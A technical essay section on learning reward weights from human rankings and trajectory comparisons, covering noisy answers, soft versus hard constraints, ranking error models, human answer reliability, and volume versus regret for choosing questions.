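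The program may never detect a wrong answer. If it chooses each comparison to split the remaining region, either answer leaves part of that region, so the region never becomes empty. Her later answers, all correct, narrow the wrong region, and the result looks as precise as if she had made no mistake. The region can become empty only if the program asks a question whose answer the region already determines, such as whether she would trade some smoothness for the same amount of lane keeping. Under the measure that assumes no errors, such a question provides zero bits, so a program that maximises bits never asks it. A few such questions are worth including as a check.

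Several methods use constraints of this kind. *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019) removes at least one group of equivalent weights after every answer and stops when the user could not tell the remaining ones apart. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) defines the set of reward functions that match every label a person has given, so one wrong label can exclude the true reward function. Market researchers met the problem earlier, in methods that shrink a region of possible weights as buyers choose between products. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia warned in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (2007) that these methods let response errors propagate, and *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* notes that they perform worse when errors are frequent.

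Each additional comparison raises the risk of ruling out the true weights. If each comparison has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the true weights remain in the possible set 59% of the time after five comparisons, 25% after 13 and 10% after 22.

### What an unreliable answer is worth

If a fraction p of answers is wrong at random, subtracting the unpredictability that comes from the mistakes leaves a comparison with an information gain of at most

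1 − p log₂(1/p) − (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

bits. The last three columns give the minimum number of comparisons needed to supply, on average, as many bits as an error-free ranking.

| Wrong answers | Most bits per comparison | To match 4 ranked features | 7 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 5 | 13 | 22 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 7 | 18 | 31 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 9 | 24 | 42 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 17 | 45 | 79 |

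Rankings contain mistakes too, so the table flatters them. Suppose a person ranks four features correctly 70% of the time, and otherwise swaps one of the three neighbouring pairs, each with probability 10%. If all 24 true orders are equally likely, so are all 24 reports, and a report has log₂ 24 = 4.58 bits of unpredictability. The mistakes account for

0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 3 × 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.36 + 1.00 = 1.36 bits.

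The ranking therefore gives 3.23 bits instead of 4.58.Aggregating 3.23 bits from comparisons with a 10% error rate would still take at least seven comparisons.

A cautious designer could keep the hard constraints but drop the doubtful ones. If errors can only swap neighbouring features in the ranking, distance still outweighs smoothness and speed, and lane keeping still outweighs speed. These three statements agree with 5 of the 24 orders, so they give 2.26 bits and never exclude the true weights under this error model. Only a program that can treat one order as more probable than another can get the other 0.97 bits.

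### Reweighting instead of deleting

A soft constraint lowers the probability of the candidates that disagree with an answer instead of removing them. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) gives a simple version, in which the program assumes an error rate β. It multiplies the probability of every candidate that agrees with the answer by 1 − β and of every other candidate by β, then rescales the total to 1. With β = 0.1, an answer multiplies the probability of the candidates that agree with it by nine relative to the rest. The opposite answer to the same question exactly cancels this change. The paper's convergence proof requires β to be higher than the true error rate, so that wrong answers don't change the probabilities too much.

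Repeating each question and taking the majority answer is a less efficient way to handle errors. With a 10% error rate, asking the same question three times gives 0.86 bits of information, while asking three different questions can give up to 1.59. The gap is larger in the paper's guarantees. To pick the right one of 1,000 candidate weight vectors with 95% confidence, its formula for repetition requires asking each question 62 times, or at least 620 answers in total, while a version of the soft method needs at most 100. Both figures are worst-case bounds, and a typical case would need far fewer answers. Repetition also doesn't correct a mistake that the person makes every time.

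### Two models of a mistaken ranking

To soften a ranking in the same way, the program needs the probability that a person with given weights would report it. In the Plackett–Luce model, the person picks the top feature first, then the best of the rest, and so on. Each feature has a strength s, and she picks it with a probability equal to its share of the strength still available. If s₁ belongs to the feature she puts first, s₂ to the second and so on,

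P(ranking | w) = s₁/(s₁ + … + sₙ) × s₂/(s₂ + … + sₙ) × … × sₙ₋₁/(sₙ₋₁ + sₙ).

A feature's strength can be its weight raised to a power θ, where a higher θ means the person ranks more reliably. With θ = 3, the weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have strengths in the proportions 64, 27, 8 and 1. The correct ranking then has probability 64/100 × 27/36 × 8/9 = 43%. The ranking that swaps lane keeping and smoothness has probability 64/100 × 8/36 × 27/28 = 14%, and the reversed ranking has probability of about 0.02%.

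The Mallows model ignores the size of the weights and counts the pairs that the report puts in the wrong order. If there are d such pairs,

P(ranking | true order) = φᵈ/Z,

where φ lies between 0 (no mistakes) and 1 (random answers), and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. For four features, Z = (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²)(1 + φ + φ² + φ³). With φ = 0.1, Z is 1.357, so the correct ranking has probability 74% and each swap of two neighbours 7.4%. More serious mistakes share the remaining 4%. The ranking gives 3.12 bits, slightly less than in the earlier example even though it is right more often, because the mistakes are spread over more orders.

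Under the Mallows model, someone with weights of 0.31 and 0.30 on two features is no more likely to swap them than someone with weights of 0.6 and 0.1. Under Plackett–Luce, mistakes are more common when the weights are close, so they lose less information. With two features and θ = 1, a person names each feature first with a probability equal to its weight. Under the uniform prior, she is wrong 25% of the time, but her answer gives 0.28 bits of information about the weights. It would give 0.19 bits if the 25% error rate were the same for all weights.

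### Combining the ranking with comparisons

Both models produce a probability for each candidate, so they combine with the noisy-choice model for trajectory comparisons by multiplication:

P(w | answers) ∝ prior(w) × P(ranking | w) × P(first choice | w) × P(second choice | w) × …

The simplex fixes the overall size of the weights, so the choice formula needs a separate number, b, to represent the person's reliability. The formula multiplies the difference in reward by b.

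Suppose the only two candidates are the true weights and the same weights with lane keeping and smoothness swapped, and that they are equally likely. Her mistaken ranking, with θ = 3, reduces the probability of the true weights to 24%. She then chooses between two drives. The first is 0.5 better on lane keeping and 0.5 worse on smoothness, so its reward is 0.05 higher than the second's under the true weights and 0.05 lower under the swapped weights. With b = 20, she picks the first drive with probability 73% under the true weights and 27% under the swapped weights. If she picks it, the probability of the true weights rises to 47%, and a second such choice raises it to 70%. If her ranking had been treated as a hard constraint, that probability would have stayed at zero.

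When there are many candidates, the program can keep a list of weight vectors with a probability for each, as *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) does. The paper warns against judging progress by the average of the list, because the average can point in exactly the right direction while the candidates are still widely spread.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the mistakes are independent once the weights are fixed. If the person pictures the wrong range for distance, she may repeat the same mistake in every statement about importance, and the program will count it as new evidence each time.

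A soft model can also behave almost like a hard one. When two drives differ greatly in reward, the choice formula may give the worse drive a probability of 1 in 3,000, so one mistaken click nearly rules out the true weights. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) simulates both kinds of error by drawing each label from such a formula and then flipping it with a small fixed probability. If a program assumes that 5% of labels are flipped, every choice has a probability of at least 1 in 20, and a few later answers can make up for a mistake.

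### How consistently people rank

People's rankings of importance are often unstable. In *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach* (Moolla, Schneider and Marten, 2025), 220 people in Germany ranked severe problems in nine areas of health, such as pain, mobility and loneliness, from worst to least bad, then did so again about two weeks later. Only 42% put the same problem first both times, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. The two rankings were significantly correlated for 36% of participants, but many of the others probably gave similar rankings too, because with only nine items even a correlation of 0.6 would not be significant.

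If errors on the two occasions were independent and spread evenly over the other eight areas, a repeat rate of 42% would mean each answer was right about 64% of the time. Naming the top feature of nine would then give about 1.1 bits of information instead of 3.17.

The same participants also chose between the worst health state and being dead, and 83% gave the same answer twice. If errors are independent, that implies an error rate of about 10% per answer. But this was a single stark comparison, and choices between two similar drives could be much less stable. The study also excluded people who gave several illogical answers, so its figures may be too favourable for both tasks.

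Group averages were far steadier than individual answers. The health values that Moolla and colleagues calculated for the whole sample hardly changed between the two surveys. Vo, Woode and Chen (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Case 1 Best-Worst Scaling*, likewise found good agreement after six months when 316 Australians judged the importance of 20 attributes of AI in healthcare, though they included only people who said their attitudes had not changed. A ranking for a reward that serves many people may therefore deserve more trust than one person's, provided the people want roughly the same thing.

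The method of asking also matters. Green and colleagues (2000), in *Testing the reliability of weight elicitation methods*, found that direct ratings gave more stable weights on a retest than dividing up a fixed number of points. But direct ratings hardly change with a feature's range, so a person can reliably repeat the same wrong weight. Bureš, Ponce and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of trial repetition and problem size on the consistency*, had 107 people rank between 3 and 10 criteria three times and told them about their inconsistencies after the first attempt. Inconsistency changed significantly over the attempts, but the change depended on the number of criteria.

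### Stated importance and actual choices

A stable ranking could still describe the wrong weights, so researchers also compare what people say about importance with what their choices imply, and the results differ widely. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between two homes or two films that varied on nine attributes, then report how heavily they had weighted each attribute. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. The reports contained 72% to 81% of the information about the fitted weights.

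Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, found much weaker agreement between the weights people stated and the weights fitted to their choices. Participants made 14 choices, each among three hypothetical schools with seven attributes. Average correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, and the stated weights predicted a different choice from the fitted ones in 16% to 21% of decisions.

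Part of the gap may come from errors in the fitted weights, which lower the correlation even if people know their own weights perfectly. Estimates of seven weights from 14 choices are much less precise than estimates of nine weights from 100 choices. Morris and colleagues also allowed for shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute, and found that only 40% of people used a full weighted sum. This suggests that many people do not choose in the way that a linear reward model assumes. In both studies, people described their weights after making the choices, which gave them practice that someone ranking driving features from scratch would lack.

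Even imperfect rankings can be a good starting point. In Netzer and Srinivasan's work on adaptive self-explication, people ranked 12 attributes of digital cameras or 14 of laptops, then divided points between pairs of attributes, with each pair chosen based on earlier answers. The resulting weights predicted people's later choices significantly better than a fast polyhedral method.

### Close calls

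Comparisons become less reliable as the options get closer in value. *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty* reviews evidence for this from choices about risk and about delayed rewards. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* (Lee and Pezzulo, 2026) lists it among the most robust patterns in research on choice. People also take longer to make these hard decisions.

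This limits how precisely real comparisons can measure a trade-off, whereas error-free ones can measure it as finely as the designer likes. As the region shrinks around the true weights, any plane through its middle passes close to them, so the person is nearly indifferent between the two drives. Suppose one drive is either better or worse by 0.01, and she is asked which. With b = 20, she answers correctly 55% of the time. Each answer then gives 0.007 bits, so one bit takes well over 100 answers. Larger differences between the drives help only until the features reach the ends of their scales.

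Closeness does not explain every mistake, however. In *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, harder choices were more inconsistent, but difficulty accounted for only about 1% of the variation in inconsistency. People chose from a continuous range of options, so the figure may not apply to pairs of drives, but it is still a reason to include a fixed rate of slips in the model.

Some answers that look like mistakes reveal a feature missing from the reward model. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports that when five volunteers compared clips of robot movements, most preferred the clip that scored lower under the task's reward, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. A model that treats such answers as noise will discount evidence of the missing feature. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites earlier findings that labellers disagree about 25% of the time and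 that standard reward models degrade once more than 10% of labels are wrong. If the labellers wanted the same thing and erred independently, 25% disagreement would mean that each was wrong about 15% of the time, which leaves at most 0.40 bits of information per answer. If they wanted different things, their individual error rates could be much lower.

### Leading people towards the model

A designer can try to change how people answer instead of changing the model to fit them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*) tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's judgements. They taught participants the reward function of a small delivery game, in which each move subtracts one point, a coin adds one and reaching the goal adds 50. Participants then compared short clips of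 play.

A person can judge a short clip by the reward it collects or by how close its decisions come to the best possible ones. A clip that picks up a coin may collect more reward than one that heads for the goal, yet contain worse decisions. If the program assumes the wrong standard, it calculates the wrong difference vector and cuts the set of possible reward functions in the wrong place, however careful the person is. The two standards always agree for complete drives that start from the same point and involve no randomness, so the problem mainly affects short clips and unpredictable environments.

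Showing people each clip's score under one of the standards shifted their answers significantly towards that standard (p < 0.01, about 40 people per group), but this requires knowing the true reward, which a designer doesn't know. Training people to apply a standard also shifted their answers towards it in the same game (p < 0.01, 10 people per group). When the trained participants moved to a new game, only those who had learned to add up rewards still conformed more than the control group. Judging decisions against the best possible play seems to have tired people, and untrained participants already came fairly close to that standard.

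Changing the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people significantly towards adding up rewards (p < 0.05, nine per group). Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with chance events, a question meant to encourage people to judge by expected outcomes, a third standard, significantly moved them towards judging decisions instead.

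Following the intended rule more closely usually led to better learned rewards, but not always. People trained to add up rewards followed that rule closely, yet the rewards learned from their answers performed worse than those from the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the rule itself, which can leave the reward poorly determined. Because participants knew the true reward, the experiments tested how people turn known values into answers. Uncertainty about one's own weights is a further source of error, which training and wording may not remove. The experiments did not include rankings of importance. For those, the corresponding step would be to state each feature's range in the question.

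### Ties and "I don't know"

A person who is unsure about a pair can leave it unranked. If she ranks distance first and speed last but cannot order lane keeping and smoothness, her answer gives 3.58 bits of information instead of the 4.58 bits from a full ranking. Guessing the order would recover little of that difference. A guess with a 70% chance of being right adds only 0.12 bits, and treating it as a hard constraint would exclude her true weights 30% of the time.

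Someone who says "these two matter about equally" may mean only that she can't order them, or she may mean, for example, that neither weight is more than 1.25 times the other. The second reading keeps 1/9 of the simplex, which gives 3.17 bits of information, far more than a strict comparison. But someone whose weights have a ratio of 1.5 might say the same thing, and that reading would rule out her true weights. Unless the question defines "about equally", it is safer to keep both orders and assume nothing about the gap.

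When people compare trajectories, an "about equal" option means they don't have to choose between two that seem equally good. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* predicts that people's answers are noisiest for such pairs. *To Go Far, Go Together* gives pairs marked "about equal" a label of one half, which favours weights that score the two trajectories about the same.

Skipped questions are harder to interpret. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes a search in which both refusals and wrong answers may become more frequent near the threshold, so a refusal suggests that the question was close to it. The simulated people in *To Go Far, Go Together* instead skip a pair when both clips are poor. A program that treats every "I don't know" as near-indifference would misinterpret those skips, and Basu and colleagues made their results worse by trying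 to predict when people would skip. Ignoring a skipped question wastes that question but leaves every candidate as probable as it was.

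## Does a smaller space lead to better behaviour?

A smaller space improves behaviour only if the rankings and bounds settle a choice the machine faces. Volume doesn't measure this, because it counts every part of the weight simplex equally. Regret, the reward lost by acting on the learned weights, measures the effect on behaviour directly. Volume and regret can give conflicting results even when there are only two drives to choose from.

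### Volume and regret in two small cases

Suppose a car can drive in only two ways:

| | Distance | Lane keeping | Smoothness | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Drive D | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If w is the weight of distance, drive C earns 0.2 + 0.6w and drive D earns 0.8 − 0.6w. Drive C is therefore better when distance has more than half the total weight.

A person now ranks the features in the order distance, lane keeping, smoothness, speed. This ranking leaves 1/24 of the simplex, but drive C is better in exactly half of the remaining region and drive D is better in the other half. At the centroid of the region, distance has a weight of 0.521, so a program that uses the centroid picks drive C. If the person's weights are nearly equal, drive C gives her a reward of 0.35 and drive D would have given her 0.65, so the regret is 0.3.

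The regret is 1.2 × (1/2 − w) when w is below 1/2 and zero otherwise. Across the ranked region, w averages 25/48, and its excess over 1/2 averages 1/16 (counting the excess as zero where w is below 1/2). The average shortfall below 1/2 is therefore 1/2 − 25/48 + 1/16 = 1/24, and the average regret is 1.2/24 = 0.05.

Without any answers, the program would use equal weights and pick drive D. The table compares the regret for people who would give this ranking:

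| Information | Choice | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | D | 0.075 | 0.6 |
| Full ranking | C | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Her preference between C and D | The one she prefers | 0 | 0 |

The ranking gives 4.58 bits and reduces the average regret by a third. Asking her to choose between C and D gives only 0.54 bits on average, if it is the first question, but it removes all the regret.

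In the second case, the car chooses between drive C and a drive E that scores 0.9 on distance and 0.4 on each other feature. Drive E scores higher than C on every feature, so it has the higher reward under every weight vector in the simplex. Average and worst-case regret are therefore zero before anyone answers a question. A full ranking would still remove 96% of the volume but would not change the car's choice.

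A drive is best under every weighting in the full simplex only if it is at least as good as the others on every feature, because each corner of the simplex puts all the weight on one feature. Once the features are ranked, the drive only needs to pass the partial-sum test against every alternative.

### How often a ranking leads to the best choice

Most real decisions fall between these two cases, so decision analysts have used simulations to measure how much a ranking usually helps. Barron and Barrett's *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (1996) established the standard test, which draws true weights at random, rebuilds weights from their ranking, and checks whether both sets select the same option. When they don't, the test measures how much value the choice loses. Danielson notes that many analysts had previously considered equal weights good enough that they didn't need to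 ask more about importance. Barron and Barrett found that rankings worked surprisingly well.

Sarabando and Dias, in *Simple procedures of choice in multicriteria problems without precise information*, designed their simulations to be comparable with such studies. They used 5,000 random problems of each size, drew the true weights uniformly from the simplex, and scaled each attribute so that the best option scored 1 and the worst 0. These are their figures for centroid weights, including success rates they reproduce from an earlier study:

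| Attributes | Options | Picks the best option | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 85% | 0.059 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 15 | 80% | 0.038 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 5 | 88% | 0.029 | 0.22 |
| 15 | 15 | 83% | 0.021 | 0.16 |

The average losses must cover only the wrong choices, because otherwise the loss from a typical wrong choice in one of the paper's other tests would exceed the largest loss reported. If correct choices count as zero, the average regret for centroid weights is only about 0.003 to 0.009.

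A ranking is therefore usually enough for choosing among a few random options, although the chosen option can still be much worse than the best one. A ranking works even better for drawing up a shortlist. At every problem size, the two options rated highest using centroid weights included the best one in at least 94% of problems.

People can also say roughly how large the gaps between the ranked features are. Lakmayer and Danielson (2025), in *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems*, simulated both kinds of answer. They averaged the results over 11 mixtures of fixed-total and freely rated true weights. The table shows how often each formula picked the best option, with equal numbers of criteria and options:

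| Criteria and options | Centroid, ranking only | Sum-reciprocal, ranking only | Sum-reciprocal, with gaps | Constant ratio, ranking only | Constant ratio, with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.3% | 85.6% | 92.9% | 78.4% | 92.9% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 81.4% | 86.3% | 79.4% | 77.7% |
| 9 | 80.4% | 79.7% | 83.1% | 80.5% | 64.1% |
| 12 | 78.7% | 78.8% | 81.2% | 77.5% | 54.2% |

With the sum-reciprocal formula, information about gaps raised the success rate by 2 to 7 percentage points. With the constant-ratio formula, the same information made choices much worse when there were many criteria. That formula multiplies the weight by 0.75 at every step of the importance scale, and a scale with gaps has more steps, so the weights probably fell too steeply. A ratio of 0.9 did much better in the larger problems. So more information about the weights can lead to worse choices if the program turns it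 into the wrong weight vector.

Lakmayer and Danielson also tested a rule that scores each option by the highest total it could get under any weights consistent with the ranking. It picked the best option 33.9% of the time with three options and 8.4% with twelve, about as often as guessing. This result is hard to believe, because an option that does well on the top criterion gets a high total under this rule, and such options are more likely than average to be the best. It may come from an error in the simulation, so it is weak evidence against the rule.

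None of these simulations measured people. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* added random mistakes to the simulated judgements, and found that ratio-based weights did about as well as rank-based weights or better. Burk and Nehring's *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* (2023) did use weights from real people, and favoured sum-reciprocal weights over centroid weights. But it mainly measured how far each formula's weights were from those people's, not the loss from bad choices.

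The choice of formula can still change behaviour. For the ranking in the first case, the sum-reciprocal formula gives distance a weight of 0.44 instead of 0.521, so the program picks drive D instead of drive C. If people's weights are as even as a Dirichlet parameter of 5 implies, only 4% of those who give this ranking put more than half of the weight on distance. Picking drive C then has an average regret of about 0.16, three times that under the uniform prior, even though the ranking leaves the same region of possible weights under both priors.

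### Why optimisation makes weight errors more costly

A simulated decision is a choice among a few random options, whereas reinforcement learning searches a huge number of trajectories for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that scores as high as possible under the learned reward. This search can find trajectories that score well only because the weights are wrong.

Suppose a person's true weights are 0.30 for distance, 0.28 for lane keeping, 0.26 for smoothness and 0.16 for speed. The program knows only her ranking and uses the centroid weights, so it gives distance far too much weight. It first tests these weights on three ordinary drives, then searches for a better one:

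| | Distance | Lane keeping | Smoothness | Speed | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drive 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Ordinary drive 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.580 |
| Ordinary drive 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.544 | 0.550 |
| Drive found by searching | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.700 | 0.518 |

The learned weights put the three ordinary drives in the right order, so the test reveals no problem. The search then finds a fourth drive, in which the car crawls along far from other traffic. This drive has the highest learned reward of the four and the lowest true reward.

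The reason is that regret depends on the differences between trajectories as well as on the errors in the weights. Let w be the true weights, ŵ the learned ones, φ* the feature totals of the truly best trajectory and φ̂ those of the chosen one. The chosen trajectory scores at least as high under ŵ, so

regret ≤ (w₁ − ŵ₁)(φ₁* − φ̂₁) + … + (wₙ − ŵₙ)(φₙ* − φ̂ₙ).

When drives are similar, their features differ little, so even large errors in the weights have little effect. A search over many trajectories can find larger differences, and it tends to select trajectories that score higher on features weighted too heavily.

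### Choosing questions by their effect on behaviour

However, many errors in the weights do no harm. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) drew 3,000 random weight vectors for a driving simulator and found the best path for each. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the losses from the resulting paths clustered around a few values, because many different weights led to nearly the same path. A question that only separates such weights reduces the volume of possible weights without improving the driving.

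Wilde and colleagues therefore choose questions by regret:

1. Draw a sample of weight vectors and find the best path for each.
2. For every two weight vectors, calculate how much a person with the first would lose by getting the second's best path, and the reverse.
3. Add the two losses and multiply the sum by the probability of each weight vector, given the answers so far.
4. Show the person the two paths with the highest result.

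The person's answer is then evidence against the weights that would have led to the worse path. In the first case above, this rule would select drives C and D for the first question. In the second, no question would be needed, because every weight vector has the same best drive.

Wilde and colleagues compared their regret rule with information gain in three simulated tasks, repeating each 200 times with up to ten noisy answers. On the standard driving task with four features, information gain learned the weights more accurately, but the two rules produced about equally good paths. In a driving task with more features, the regret rule brought the average loss close to zero after eight questions. Information gain made little progress after the sixth question, and its median loss was still about 5% after ten.

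The difference was largest for a mobile robot with 19 weights. Both rules learned the weights equally badly, but the regret rule found the best path in nearly all trials after five questions, while information gain still had an average loss of about 15% after eight. The regret rule's questions were also easier to answer on the four-feature driving task. Simulated users had a 94% chance of answering them correctly, compared with 84% for information gain. The researchers did not test the rules with real people, and they measured success by the same kind of loss that the regret rule targets.

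Finding the best trajectory for every sampled weight vector can require a lot of computation. The rule is meant for finding the best trajectory, as Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) point out in *APReL*, and this is a narrower goal than learning the reward. A designer may also need the reward to rank other trajectories correctly, for example to train a policy that cannot reach the best one.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer decide which kind of behaviour matters. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that is high when two weight vectors behave alike, for instance when they rank a set of trajectories similarly. The program then picks the question that maximises the expected value of

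average of f(w, w′) over pairs of weights drawn from the updated distribution.

The true weights are unknown, so the method treats each sampled vector in turn as the true one. Once all the likely weights produce the same behaviour, further questions have no value, even if the remaining region of possible weights is large. The method can compare rankings without a path planner. Information gain is the special case in which f is the logarithm of a weight vector's updated probability.

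Suppose every drive on the roads where the car will operate is about equally smooth. The weight on smoothness then hardly affects how the drives rank, so this method would use few questions to learn it. Choosing questions by information gain would still lead to questions about that weight if the drives used in the questions varied in smoothness.

Ellis and colleagues tested the method in three experiments that applied the learned reward in a new setting. The first used artificial trajectories with 15 features, most of which had a different distribution in the new setting. In the second, a simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and the reward was then tested on a different arm. In the third, they learned a reward for writing quality from Reddit comments about pets' health and applied it to comments about philosophy.

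The new method beat information gain in all three, by up to 85%. The answers were again simulated, and about 95% of them were correct. On the Reddit task, the method ranked comments better with an f designed to predict people's answers than with the f designed for ranking.

More recent work has also moved towards behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues score a pair of trajectories by the gap in reward differences. This gap equals the sum of the two losses in the regret rule if those losses are differences in reward and each trajectory is the best for the weights at its end of the gap. But the trajectories they invent need not be the best for any weights, so their method doesn't require a planner.

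### The case for volume

Regret and trajectory rankings must be measured on particular trajectories. Ellis and colleagues say these should represent the setting where the reward will be used, which a designer may not know in advance. If a car learns its reward from motorway drives, questions that matter only in a car park seem worthless, and the reward may later fail in car parks. Volume can be measured without listing environments and does not favour any of them, but it does depend on how the designer scales the features.

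There is also a theoretical reason to learn the weights themselves. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers an unknown reward for each state of the world, added to the known reward of a task. Two such unknown rewards lead to the same best behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant. Similarly, any two different weight vectors on the simplex rank some imaginable pair of drives differently, so any further narrowing could matter for some choice between drives.

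Wilde and colleagues found some support for both views when they moved the other car to new starting positions. The loss with the original starting position predicted the loss with the new ones well (a correlation of 0.92), while the error in the weights predicted it poorly (0.28). But when the weights were almost exactly right, the best path was right in every test. For the mobile robot, neither measure predicted performance on new routes, because each feature described one part of the building and a route gives little information about the parts it doesn't pass through.

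A small volume alone doesn't guarantee low regret, because the region can still be long. Suppose the designer knows nothing about the environment except that each feature total lies between 0 and 1. A program that uses equal weights can have a regret as high as 1, and one that uses the centroid after a full ranking can still have a regret of 0.92. For example, suppose one drive scores 1 on distance and 0 on everything else, and another scores 0.08 on distance and 1 on everything else. The two drives get the same total under the centroid weights, so the program may choose the second. For someone who cares almost only about distance, the regret is then nearly 0.92.

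Knowing that every feature has at least a tenth of the weight gives 2.21 bits, less than half the 4.58 bits from the ranking. But if the program uses equal weights, this bound lowers the worst possible regret to 0.6. A designer who wants a reward that works in unknown environments should therefore check how far apart the remaining weight vectors are, as well as how much volume they fill.
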